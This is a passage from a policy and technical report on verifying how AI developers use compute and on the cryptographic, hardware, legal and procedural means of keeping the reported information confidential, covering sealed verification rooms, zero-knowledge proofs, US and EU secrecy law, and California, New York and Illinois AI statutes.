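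Checking answers that a finished model gave to users looks easier. Cankaya argues that a computer can reproduce such an answer exactly if it knows the type of chip, the weights, the software, how the developer divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips handled together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the developer would need to log just one extra number. Cankaya demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, using a program that imitates the chips' rounding. The other details include secrets that network records might otherwise reveal, so they too would have to stay inside the room.

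### Catching work that nobody recorded

If a company runs a forbidden job and leaves it out of the log, the records in the log may all be true and so pass the check in the sealed room. The three main designs differ mostly in how they deal with omitted jobs.

Shavit proposes sampling chips as well as records. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip would save a hash of the model weights in that chip's memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explained each hash they found. For a developer with 100,000 H100s and a rule that applies above roughly 10^25 FLOP, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run that reached at least twice the limit. Watching 10 million faster chips worldwide for runs of that size would take about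 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Baker and colleagues, in a paper led by researchers at the American think tank RAND, propose adding devices outside the chips. Network taps would record a random sample of the messages between chips, and other sensors would measure power draw or temperature. Trusted computers would compare these readings with the developer's declarations. If the readings implied 100 chip-hours of work for every 80 declared, the developer would have to explain the other 20.

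That comparison has a margin of error, which matters more as companies grow. If a company with a million H100s could hide 5% of its computing, it could secretly use 50,000 chips. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, more than the former American reporting threshold.

Cankaya would instead tap all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers. A piece of glass fiber splits the light in the cable, and a simple device hashes every packet without interpreting it. Any job that communicates with the outside leaves hashes, which the data center's owner must be able to explain. The tap ignores traffic between chips within the group, so the evidence excludes the records that reveal a model's layout and size. This also makes the design less suitable for training, since a large run would need either one enormous group or much faster taps inside it.

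The table compares the three designs.

| | Shavit | Baker and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system captures | Random copies of weights, plus a log of each training run | Chip logs, samples of network traffic, power and other readings | All traffic in and out of a group of servers |
| Who holds the full records | The developer | Monitoring devices hold the readings; the developer holds its models, data and code | The data center's owner |
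| Where computers analyze them | A sealed cluster that both sides trust | Trusted computers inside or outside the data center | A sealed room inside the data center |
| What leaves | Hashes, and "passed" or "failed" | An agreed amount, such as "passed" or "failed" | Hashes, and a minimal verdict |
| What exists | Hashing and signed chip software; no reliable check of a training log | Early forms of confidential computing; no trusted clusters | Commercial taps and fiber splitters; no finished system |

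None of these systems can check a data center that the verifier doesn't know about. Both Shavit and Baker et al. therefore also propose tracking AI chips from the factory onwards.

### Who builds the computer in the room?

A computer supplied by the verifier might smuggle secrets out. One supplied by the prover might approve false records.

Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring devices that the prover and the verifier both examine and perhaps design together. The devices would be as simple as possible, with published designs, and the prover could scan them and take apart a random few. The verifier would supply and operate the computers in a separate cluster, while the prover controlled what went in and out of the building.

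Cankaya thinks rival states will never fully trust the same complex chip, and cites a review of nuclear inspection technology that found no accepted way to prove an electronic system has no weaknesses. The draft proposes at least three computers with different hardware and software, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each receives the same records and does the same work. No output is released unless their answers agree, so the prover's computer can block a leak and the verifier's can block a false pass.

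The main drawback is that a computer built by the verifier holds the prover's secrets in readable form, and only the room around that computer keeps them from leaking. The work also costs at least three times as much, and any of the computers can stop the process by giving a wrong answer.

To do this work quickly, each side would probably need AI chips that it didn't build and can't fully trust. Cankaya would put a simple, trusted computer in charge of them. This computer would give the chips the inputs but withhold the prover's claimed answer. A compromised chip couldn't copy that answer, so it would have to do the calculation to match it.

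### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to protect data inside a chip, much as a sealed room protects it with walls and guards. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes it as protecting data while a computer is using it, in addition to the usual protection in storage and transit. The chip runs a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's own operating system can't read.

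Suppose a regulator wants to run secret test questions on a developer's secret model:

1. Both sides read the test program and approve it.
2. The chip loads the program into protected memory and signs an attestation, a statement of which software it is running.
3. Each side checks the signature. The developer then releases the key to its encrypted model, and the regulator releases the key to its encrypted questions.
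4. The chip runs the test and signs the result.

If everything works, the regulator can test the model without seeing it or showing the developer the questions. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of such tests with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Companies including Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built versions of the technology or announced plans to.

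A cloud customer can use the same protection to hide its code and data from its provider, but this would hide much less from someone who watches the network or the power supply. LLMPrism, for example, needs only the size, timing and route of messages, so encrypting their contents would probably not stop it from revealing how a customer divides its model.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that an attestation from a trusted computer can show that a result came from a certain program and input, or that data came from a certain source, but not that the source was accurate. If a developer feeds in a false job log, the chip will process it and sign the result. So the developer still needs to commit to its records, and someone still needs to check them.

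Confidential computing relies on hardware that researchers have often broken. Intel reported 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own confidential computing products and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The developer also has the chip in its own building. Shavit writes that security specialists generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to defeat a chip's protections, though inspectors could often find the damage afterwards.

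How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. A company that must obey its national regulator takes a large risk if it tampers with a chip, and both the company and the regulator may be willing to trust the manufacturer. A state that suspects a rival of cheating has much less reason to trust a chip that the rival made or keeps in its building. Baker and colleagues conclude that the current and next generations of AI chips are unlikely to be secure enough for checks between rival states, though they don't rule it out.

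### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would need neither a sealed room nor a trusted chip. The prover does a calculation on its own computers and produces a proof, which is a file that the verifier can check with ordinary software. The proof shows that the prover knows some secret data w for which

C(x, w) = y

Here C is a program, x is an input and y is the result, and the verifier knows all three. For example, x could be a user's question and the hash of an approved model, w the model's weights, and y the answer the user received. The proof shows that the approved model gave that answer, and the verifier learns nothing about the weights beyond what the question, the hash and the answer reveal.

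The difficulty is that producing a proof takes much longer than running the model. Cankaya bases an estimate on zkLLM, a system from April 2024 that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters processing 2,048 tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, the same chip could process the tokens in less than half a second, so the proof took roughly 1,900 times as long. An earlier system needed about an hour, 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory for a model with only 81 million parameters. Newer software and specialized chips may have reduced these times. A survey that Cankaya cites found proposals for hardware that would make proofs 10 to 100 times faster.

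zkLLM is far too slow to prove a whole frontier training run. Its time per proof grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that held for Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 A100s would need about 66 years to prove that the model had processed its 15.6 trillion training tokens. This estimate excludes the time needed to prove the weight updates.

Random sampling makes the method more practical for a model that serves users. One A100 could produce about 108 proofs a day for the 13-billion-parameter model, so three A100s could prove a daily sample of 300 answers. In Cankaya's example, a company with 200,000 chips sets aside 100 to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof is valid, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's answers broke the rule. A model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs.

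Standard versions of these proofs keep the weights secret but reveal the program C, which contains the model's design, including the number and size of its layers. The verifier can calculate the number of parameters from these, which the developer may have been trying to protect. Researchers have built proofs that hide the design of an older type of image-recognition network, but these still reveal the network's approximate size.

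The proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions. This barely affects quality, with the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity (prediction error) rising from 6.520 to 6.528. But the model inside the proof may sometimes choose a different word from the one the real service sent. The verifier then has to allow for small differences, and a developer could try to use that allowance to conceal cheating. Reproducing the chips' exact rounding inside a proof would solve this, but Cankaya describes doing so as an open problem.

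### What can still get out

#### The answer

A sealed room that gives 300 yes-or-no answers a day releases at most 109,500 bits a year, or about 14 kilobytes. At that rate, releasing the 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would take about 59 million years. But 14 kilobytes is enough for a 2,000-word description of a training method, and nine bits can identify any date in a year. Limiting output therefore protects weights and training data very well, but short secrets much less.

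The prover can reduce the danger by approving the questions in advance. It would then expect nearly every answer to be "passed", and an unexpected answer would stand out. However, a prover that knows the tests can prepare for them. Shavit sees an advantage in keeping some tests secret, because a cheater that has already committed to its records can't know which tricks the verifier will look for. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the agreed program restrict what a secret test can do. For example, the test could be allowed to run the model but not to read individual weights.

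A computer in the room that was rigged to leak information could also send a message through deliberate faults. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one bit, but if the computer could select which of the day's 300 checks to spoil, a single fault could carry about eight bits. The two sides would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

#### Sampled fragments and labels

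In a sealed room, no person reads the sampled records. An auditor who read 300 of them a day would see more than 100,000 a year, which could be enough to piece together a research program.

Labels can leak information even when the records aren't released. Under Cankaya's design, the prover may tell the verifier that one group of hashes represents an answer to a user and another represents a file download, so that the verifier can choose what to check. A full set of labels would show roughly how much of the traffic came from customers and when it rose or fell. Labeling only broad groups would reveal less, but the verifier would have to check larger blocks of records to find what it wanted.

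#### Hidden signals

A computer with no network connection can still send information by varying its power use, radio emissions or noise. At one kilobit per second, a hidden channel would take about 205 years to send Llama's weights but less than two minutes to send 14 kilobytes of text.

Cankaya thinks metal enclosures, power-line filters and jamming could realistically keep hidden channels from the monitored servers below a few kilobits per second. That may be enough to stop a prover from secretly running large jobs and getting the results out. The sealed room needs much stricter protection because even a few leaked bits could matter there. It may occupy only three server racks, so guarding it closely is more practical than guarding the whole data center.

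Answers leave Cankaya's room through equipment that the prover controls. The equipment converts each light signal to an electrical signal and sends out new light at times that the prover sets. This removes any message hidden in the timing or color of the original light. The verifier's computer gets a copy of what went out, so it can detect whether the prover changed the answer. The verifier's questions enter through a data diode, a link that carries signals only inwards.

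#### The verifier's equipment

A tap that sees all of a data center's traffic would be well suited to spying. To guard against this, the prover receives a copy of everything the tap sends and calculates the same hashes from its own stored traffic. Any extra data sent by the tap would show up as a difference between the two.

The computers in the room hold more information than the taps do, because they need readable records to repeat the work. Shavit wants the cluster to have no permanent storage. Cankaya describes checking that a machine's memory is empty by filling all of it with random data, then requesting pieces from random places faster than the machine could fetch them from elsewhere. If every answer is correct, the machine has no room left for anything else. For a group of servers, this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives. Early experiments have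 begun, but storage chips may have spare capacity that the method can't reach. Until someone solves that, it would be safer never to let the verifier's machines leave the site intact.

#### The inspectors' memory

An inspector who installs taps or examines chips will see how many racks there are, how the cables run and perhaps which suppliers the company uses, and nobody can erase that knowledge afterwards.

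Shavit would let companies send the sampled chips to a neutral site, with their storage drives removed, so that inspectors would not have to enter the data center. Baker and colleagues would have staff of the inspected party accompany inspectors at all times, as in nuclear inspections, and would limit employee interviews to a narrow list of agreed questions. Cankaya would automate as much of the checking as possible, but people would still have to guard the equipment and occasionally inspect it.

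### Comparing customers across providers

Finding a training run spread over several cloud providers may require these rivals to compare customer records. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) suggest that providers share customer identifiers instead of names, either with each other or with a central regulator. Hashing alone would not hide the names, because a provider could hash the name of every AI company it knew and look for matches.

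Private matching is a way to find the customers on both of two lists without revealing the rest. In one common version, both providers turn each customer's verified identity into a number, h, by the same rule. One provider raises its numbers to a secret power, a, and the other raises its numbers to a secret power, b. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the numbers it receives. The order makes no difference:

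(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

In this arithmetic, the providers keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large number, which makes it impractical to work backwards to h. A customer on both lists produces the same final code twice, and all the other codes look random.

Each provider would still learn from a match that one of its customers also rents from a competitor. To avoid this, the providers could send the final codes to a regulator, along with compute totals that only the regulator could decrypt. In the earlier example of a run split between two providers, the regulator would see two entries with the same code and add up their totals. It could then ask for the customer's name. Each provider would learn only how many large customers the other had, and each could obscure its own number by adding made-up entries.

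The providers would have to keep their records long enough for matching to link all the parts of a run. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer would want to finish a model within about 18 months, so the lists would need to go back at least that far. A developer could also rent from each provider through a different shell company. Matching would then find nothing unless the providers had traced every customer to its real owner.

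## Laws and procedures that keep reported information secret

When a regulator asks a cloud company to name the customer behind a matching code, an official learns who the customer is and how much computing it used. Laws and office procedures have to keep that official from telling others, because encryption can't. They are better at preventing publication than at stopping someone from quietly using what they have read.

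### When a compute figure is a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects business information, including plans, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets much the same test.

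A developer's exact training compute would probably qualify for legal protection, because it helps a rival estimate the cost of catching up and outsiders can't calculate it for most recent closed models. It would still probably qualify if there were a public estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten. The date of a planned run would probably qualify too. The size of a cluster is less likely to qualify if anyone with a satellite photograph can estimate it to within a factor of 1.4. The fact that GPT-6 Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips stopped being secret when OpenAI's president disclosed it.

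Trade-secret law forbids getting a secret by theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence, but not by observation and calculation. A rival can therefore lawfully work out a developer's compute from a published range and an energy figure. The law offers little protection against such inferences unless the person making them had promised confidentiality, as an auditor would.

A figure can stay protected after a developer reports it to an authority. The leading American case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about data that the chemical company Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that owners lose them by telling people who have no obligation to keep them confidential. Whether the government owed Monsanto compensation for disclosing its data depended on when the company filed it. Between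 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed secrecy for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing it could be a taking of their property. From 1978 the law allowed the agency to disclose much of the data, and a company that filed anyway could not claim to have expected secrecy.

A developer needs the promise of confidentiality before it files. If a statute said in advance that the government would publish compute totals, developers might have no claim to compensation, though this isn't settled. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public, even though the companies had fair warning of it. Even if a developer did receive compensation, its compute total would no longer be secret.

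### American federal law

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would have protected information in the Commerce Department's proposed quarterly notices if the President considered it confidential or the company requested confidential treatment. Officials may not disclose such information unless the President decides that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

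The clause restricts disclosure but not use, so it would not have stopped officials from using a developer's plans for another purpose.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone outside the government. Courts used to ask whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now counts as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, though the Court left open whether the promise is necessary. A compute report filed under section 705 would probably meet both conditions.

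An agency must still release whatever it can separate from the confidential parts. That might include the number of notices it received, which is sensitive when at most 15 companies exceed the thresholds.

An older law, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, business secrets they learned at work. Violators can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs. Someone who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act.

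These penalties deter officials from emailing a file to a competitor, but they are less useful against an official who joins the competitor and advises it to launch a month early. The Trade Secrets Act applies to a person "being an officer or employee" of the government, which seems to exclude former officials. Other trade-secret laws still bind them, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the advice came from a secret and not from experience.

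### What companies and advocates asked for in 2024

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that proposed the notices, asked for comments on how often companies should report and how it should store the reports. Those that replied in October 2024 included two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, also replied. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stricter AI rules, gave its views in *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

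| Group | How often companies should report | How BIS should protect the reports |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Once or twice a year | Published security protocols, data minimisation, a safer method than email, an explicit FOIA exemption |
| SIIA | Once or twice a year | Isolated storage, access controls, limits on copying data out, no email |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Once a year | Confidential treatment, secure storage, a FOIA exemption |
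| Center for AI Policy | Every quarter, as proposed | An encrypted file-sharing platform |

There was little disagreement about storage. SIIA said email was a poor choice even for encrypted files, because if the sender emails the password separately, an intruder who gets into the inbox finds both. It suggested a web portal like the one CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, uses to collect statements about software security, although an intruder had entered a different CISA system nine months earlier.

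The groups disagreed about frequency. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. All three business groups thought this estimate was too low. The Center for AI Policy considered the cost minimal compared with the cost of building large models or running clusters.

The business groups objected to quarterly reports because of the work involved, but fewer reports would also expose less information. A reader who sees only one forecast a year can't see a planned run being delayed from one quarter to the next. Less frequent reports would also have left gaps in what BIS knew. Each notice covered plans for the following six months, so an annual notice on January 15 would have covered runs planned up to mid-July, and a run planned for September might never have appeared in a forecast. Two notices a year would have covered that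 run, but a run that a company approved in February and began in April would have started before the next forecast.

CCIA also suggested that a company whose cluster or model had not changed should only have to confirm that it was still operating. This would save work and keep the company from resending the same sensitive details, with little downside for the regulator.

### When a provider's monitoring becomes a search

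Developers can see what they put in their own reports, but a cloud provider may report on its customers without their knowledge. In the United States, the Constitution limits how far the government can compel such reporting. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines when a provider that monitors its customers is searching on the government's behalf.

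The Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a private company acts as a government agent, so Lu turns to cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images if they find them, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not acting as a government agent when it scanned customers' files, because no law required it to scan. By the same reasoning, the Commerce Department's proposed rule for cloud companies probably would not have made them government agents, since it covered only training runs they already knew about.

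A law ordering providers to search customers' data for dangerous models would be riskier. If providers started searching only when the law required it, any claim that they were enforcing their own terms of use would be hard to believe.

Appeals courts are split two to two on whether officials may open a file without a warrant when software has flagged it as illegal and no employee has checked it. The same question would arise if a classifier flagged a customer's job as training and an official then asked for the data behind the result. If the provider's staff checked the job first, the government would have a stronger case for proceeding without a warrant, but more people would have seen the customer's records.

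Even if the provider is acting for the government, the Fourth Amendment applies only if the customer has a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information collected. People generally have no such expectation for information they voluntarily give a company in the ordinary course of its business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the phone numbers a person dialed, which it distinguished from what was said on the calls. Lu expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs like dialed numbers, and encrypted models and training data like the conversation.

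The second half of that prediction is disputed. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting something can't create a right to privacy, because encryption is like writing in a foreign language. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since given more weight to how much digital records reveal and how hard it is to avoid creating them.

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, also limits what the government can make companies say. The government can usually require disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. A report of a training run's dates and amount of compute should meet that standard, but a provider's opinion on whether the model could help hackers might not. Lu argues that an order to build a way around customers' encryption would be unconstitutional because it would force the provider to write code that contradicts its own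 promises. This is the least certain part of the article, because courts disagree about when code counts as speech. The best-known test case ended without a ruling in 2016, when the FBI found another way into an iPhone that it had wanted Apple to unlock.

The distinction between usage records and content works less well for network records than for invoices, because network records can show how a developer divides its model even if nobody reads a message. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected location records held by phone companies, partly because they revealed so much about a person's life. A developer could make a similar argument about months of detailed network records, although judges may care less about protecting a company's engineering than a person's privacy. If the argument succeeded, officials would generally need a warrant, which Heim and colleagues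 had already suggested as one way to obtain providers' records.

### Three state laws

Since the federal reporting scheme ended, states have passed their own laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers do not have to disclose how much compute they used, but they must publish a report with each new model above the threshold, so each report reveals that the model exceeded that threshold.

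Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and they must keep the redacted text for five years. The law gives officials no routine right to read that text.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. By default, they do this every three months. The summaries may concern models that the public has never heard of, so only staff with a specific need to know can read them. The summaries, serious incident reports and whistleblower reports are all exempt from the state's public-records law.

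Under SB 53, California may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. It must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets or security, but may then send the reports anyway. The law sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for developers, but no penalty of its own for an official who leaks information.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315) goes further by requiring audits. Tam's *United States*, a legal overview from November 2026, reports that annual independent audits begin in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, auditors must get everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor and the audited company may not have a financial interest in each other, and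 the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill before the governor signed it. The developer would post a redacted audit report within 30 days and send the same version to the state's attorney general and emergency agency. The auditor would be the only outsider certain to have seen everything. This keeps secrets out of government systems, but it makes the choice of auditor very important. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that a Republican leader complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being the auditor. Legislators then amended the bill to specify who could audit and how auditors should protect proprietary information.

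New York's RAISE Act is closer to California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes all three as part of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Redactions in published documents | Yes, with reasons | Yes, on similar grounds | Yes, but auditors see the originals |
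| Reports to the state | Incidents and summaries of internal risks, both exempt from public-records law | Incidents | Incidents and summaries of internal risks; BillTrack50 notes that some information is exempt from public-records law |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required every year |

California's law has been in force the longest. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that the law is meant to let companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. According to the report, California still has to settle how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. It also needs better ways to evaluate models and has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Americans for Responsible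 Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law offered no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

California may soon collect more information from AI developers. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state is speeding up two new laws, one on independent organizations that assess AI models and one on a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November 2026 a panel of experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom also recommended licensing auditors. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the panel wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development.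 That figure would be much more sensitive than a notice that a model had passed 10^26 operations, because rivals could learn from it how heavily a company relies on AI for its own research. If legislators adopt the idea, they will have to decide whether the public needs the figure or only the state does.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to record the compute, energy and size figures in the documentation form described earlier, and to give them to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Businesses that build products on a model get separate documents, which cover its architecture and parameter count but not compute. Developers may protect trade secrets when they write these documents, so the businesses may learn only the model's rough size.

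The European Commission's power to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can start with an informal dialogue. If it makes a formal request, it must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the documents it receives are not enough, it can examine the model or appoint outside experts to do so. The Act does not require the Commission to announce a request, so a developer could be answering one without its rivals or customers knowing.

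Article 78 sets the confidentiality rules. They bind the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts. These people must

- protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code;
- ask only for data that is strictly necessary;
- have adequate cybersecurity;
- delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

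The last duty, deletion, goes beyond the American rules on disclosure because files the regulator has deleted can't leak from it. But the article sets no deadline, and officials can nearly always find a reason to keep a file longer. Deletion also destroys evidence that might later expose a false report. The AI Office could avoid this by keeping a hash of the documents, as long as the developer still had the originals.

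The Commission may also share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. The developer then relies on a government it never dealt with to keep that information secure.

The EU places stricter limits on departing officials than the United States does. Its treaties oblige officials to keep professional secrets even after their duties end. Its staff rules require them to report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and the institution they worked for can forbid a job related to their recent work that conflicts with its interests.

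### Procedures for the people who read the records

Laws mostly punish leaks after they happen. Everyday procedures try to prevent them, or at least to make them easy to trace.

| Procedure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named readers | Only people on a list can open a record | They can still talk about it |
| Separate storage | The records stay on a system with no link to email or the office network | Inconvenient, so staff may make copies elsewhere |
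| Ban on other uses | Readers may use a record only to answer the stated question | Breaches are hard to prove |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Readers may not own shares in the developer, its rivals or its suppliers, or negotiate a job with them | Few experts have no such ties |
| Later-employment rules | Readers must wait before joining a competitor | The ban may be unenforceable |
| Access logs | The system records who opened what, and when | They don't show what a reader remembers |
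| Deletion dates | The system erases records on a fixed day | Evidence goes too |
| Breach notices | The authority must tell the developer quickly about a possible intrusion | Early notices may be false alarms |

Limiting how many people can read the reported information probably does the most to keep it secret. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten readers (1 − 0.99^10) and about 63% with 100.

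Logs and breach notices matter because a developer can't respond to a theft it doesn't know about. CISA's warning about the chemical plants' files came nearly five months after the intrusion. With the same delay, the 116-day training run in an earlier example would have finished before the developer was warned, too late to protect the weights more closely during training.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

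In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can see far more than a regulator who receives a quarterly email, so secrecy procedures matter more for them and are harder to apply.

Suppose an evaluator has to check that a company trains its next model only with agreed safeguards in place. The evaluator needs the training schedule and the job logs, but not the revenue from each customer. The company could therefore give the evaluator an account that opens only the relevant systems. However, the evaluator may not know at the start which systems are relevant, and the company has an interest in defining them narrowly. One solution would be to let the evaluator request more access at any time and publish how many requests the company refuses.

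If evaluators' notes never leave the company's computers, nobody can steal them from an evaluator's laptop, but the company could read them, which would make the evaluators less independent. An access log has the same drawback, because it shows the company which files the evaluators find suspicious. The evaluators could encrypt their notes, store them on site and hold the only key, while the company checked only what they took out of the building. A third party could keep the log and open it if someone suspected a leak.

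If one organization embeds staff at two companies, it should use separate teams so that nobody carries one company's results to the other. Separate teams would find it harder to judge whether one company's precautions were weaker than the other's, so a senior colleague might need to compare the teams' conclusions without seeing the technical details.

Later employment is probably the hardest problem, because few people have the right skills and they change jobs often. Ziosi and colleagues list three contributors to the Carnegie report who have since gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them took secrets with them, but evaluators come from the same small group of experts. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in California, which generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, so a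 one-year ban in an evaluator's contract would probably be void there. The evaluator's employer could instead pay for a long notice period without access to either company. Most of what the evaluator knew about schedules would go out of date in that time, but knowledge of training methods would stay useful for longer.

Evaluators also have to be able to report what they find. A company could label an embarrassing conclusion confidential, so the agreement should let the company remove trade secrets from a report but not the evaluator's conclusions. Someone else should settle disputes. American trade-secret law protects a person who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees, so they would not cover an evaluator employed by another organization. Newsom's panel recommended extending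 such protections to contractors and former employees.

Even well-protected evaluators may hold back if they want the company to invite them again. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies. Evaluators would then depend less on pleasing the company, but the company would have less say over who reads its secrets.

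### The unpublished White House framework

Rules that protect trade secrets can also shield companies and officials from criticism. A recent dispute concerns the federal government's reviews of new AI models. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The administration finished the framework by August 1 but did not publish it.

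In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the White House previewed an AI review framework with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies because everyone else has to prepare for a review without knowing the rules.

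In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may review powerful models and should keep some technical details of its tests secret. De Mooy objects that outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers, what happens when the 30-day period ends, who gets early access to a model, or how a developer can appeal. De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent. For decades, the government has published the encryption strengths and chip speeds that trigger those controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

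There are good reasons to keep test questions secret and filings confidential. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass the test, and a foreign government could learn which dangers American officials can detect. Companies might also stop volunteering if their filings became public. These reasons don't explain why the length of a review or the route of appeal should be secret.

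It is harder to decide whether to publish the threshold, because a developer that knows it can stay just below it. De Mooy concedes this about compute thresholds, and would use a published number only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do. But if the threshold is secret, developers can't tell whether they will be reviewed, so they can't plan for it.

De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the government decided. Only a few companies train models this large, so readers might match a long review with a delayed launch. But the model would usually be on sale by the time the figures were published, so knowing about the delay would be of little use to a rival.

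Keeping the framework secret also makes it harder to protect companies' information. Outsiders can't tell whether officials have collected more than they need unless they know the purpose of each question. The companies that have read the framework could object, but they may hesitate to quarrel with a government that can delay their products. De Mooy notes that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days earlier that summer.

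Companies' own redactions raise a similar suspicion. Under SB 53, the developer decides what to redact, and readers can't tell whether a redaction covers a trade secret or a failed safety test. This limits the mandatory transparency that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. An auditor with access to the originals, as in Illinois, could check each redaction and publish how many were unjustified, without revealing the redacted text.

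## How arms inspections protected industrial and military secrets

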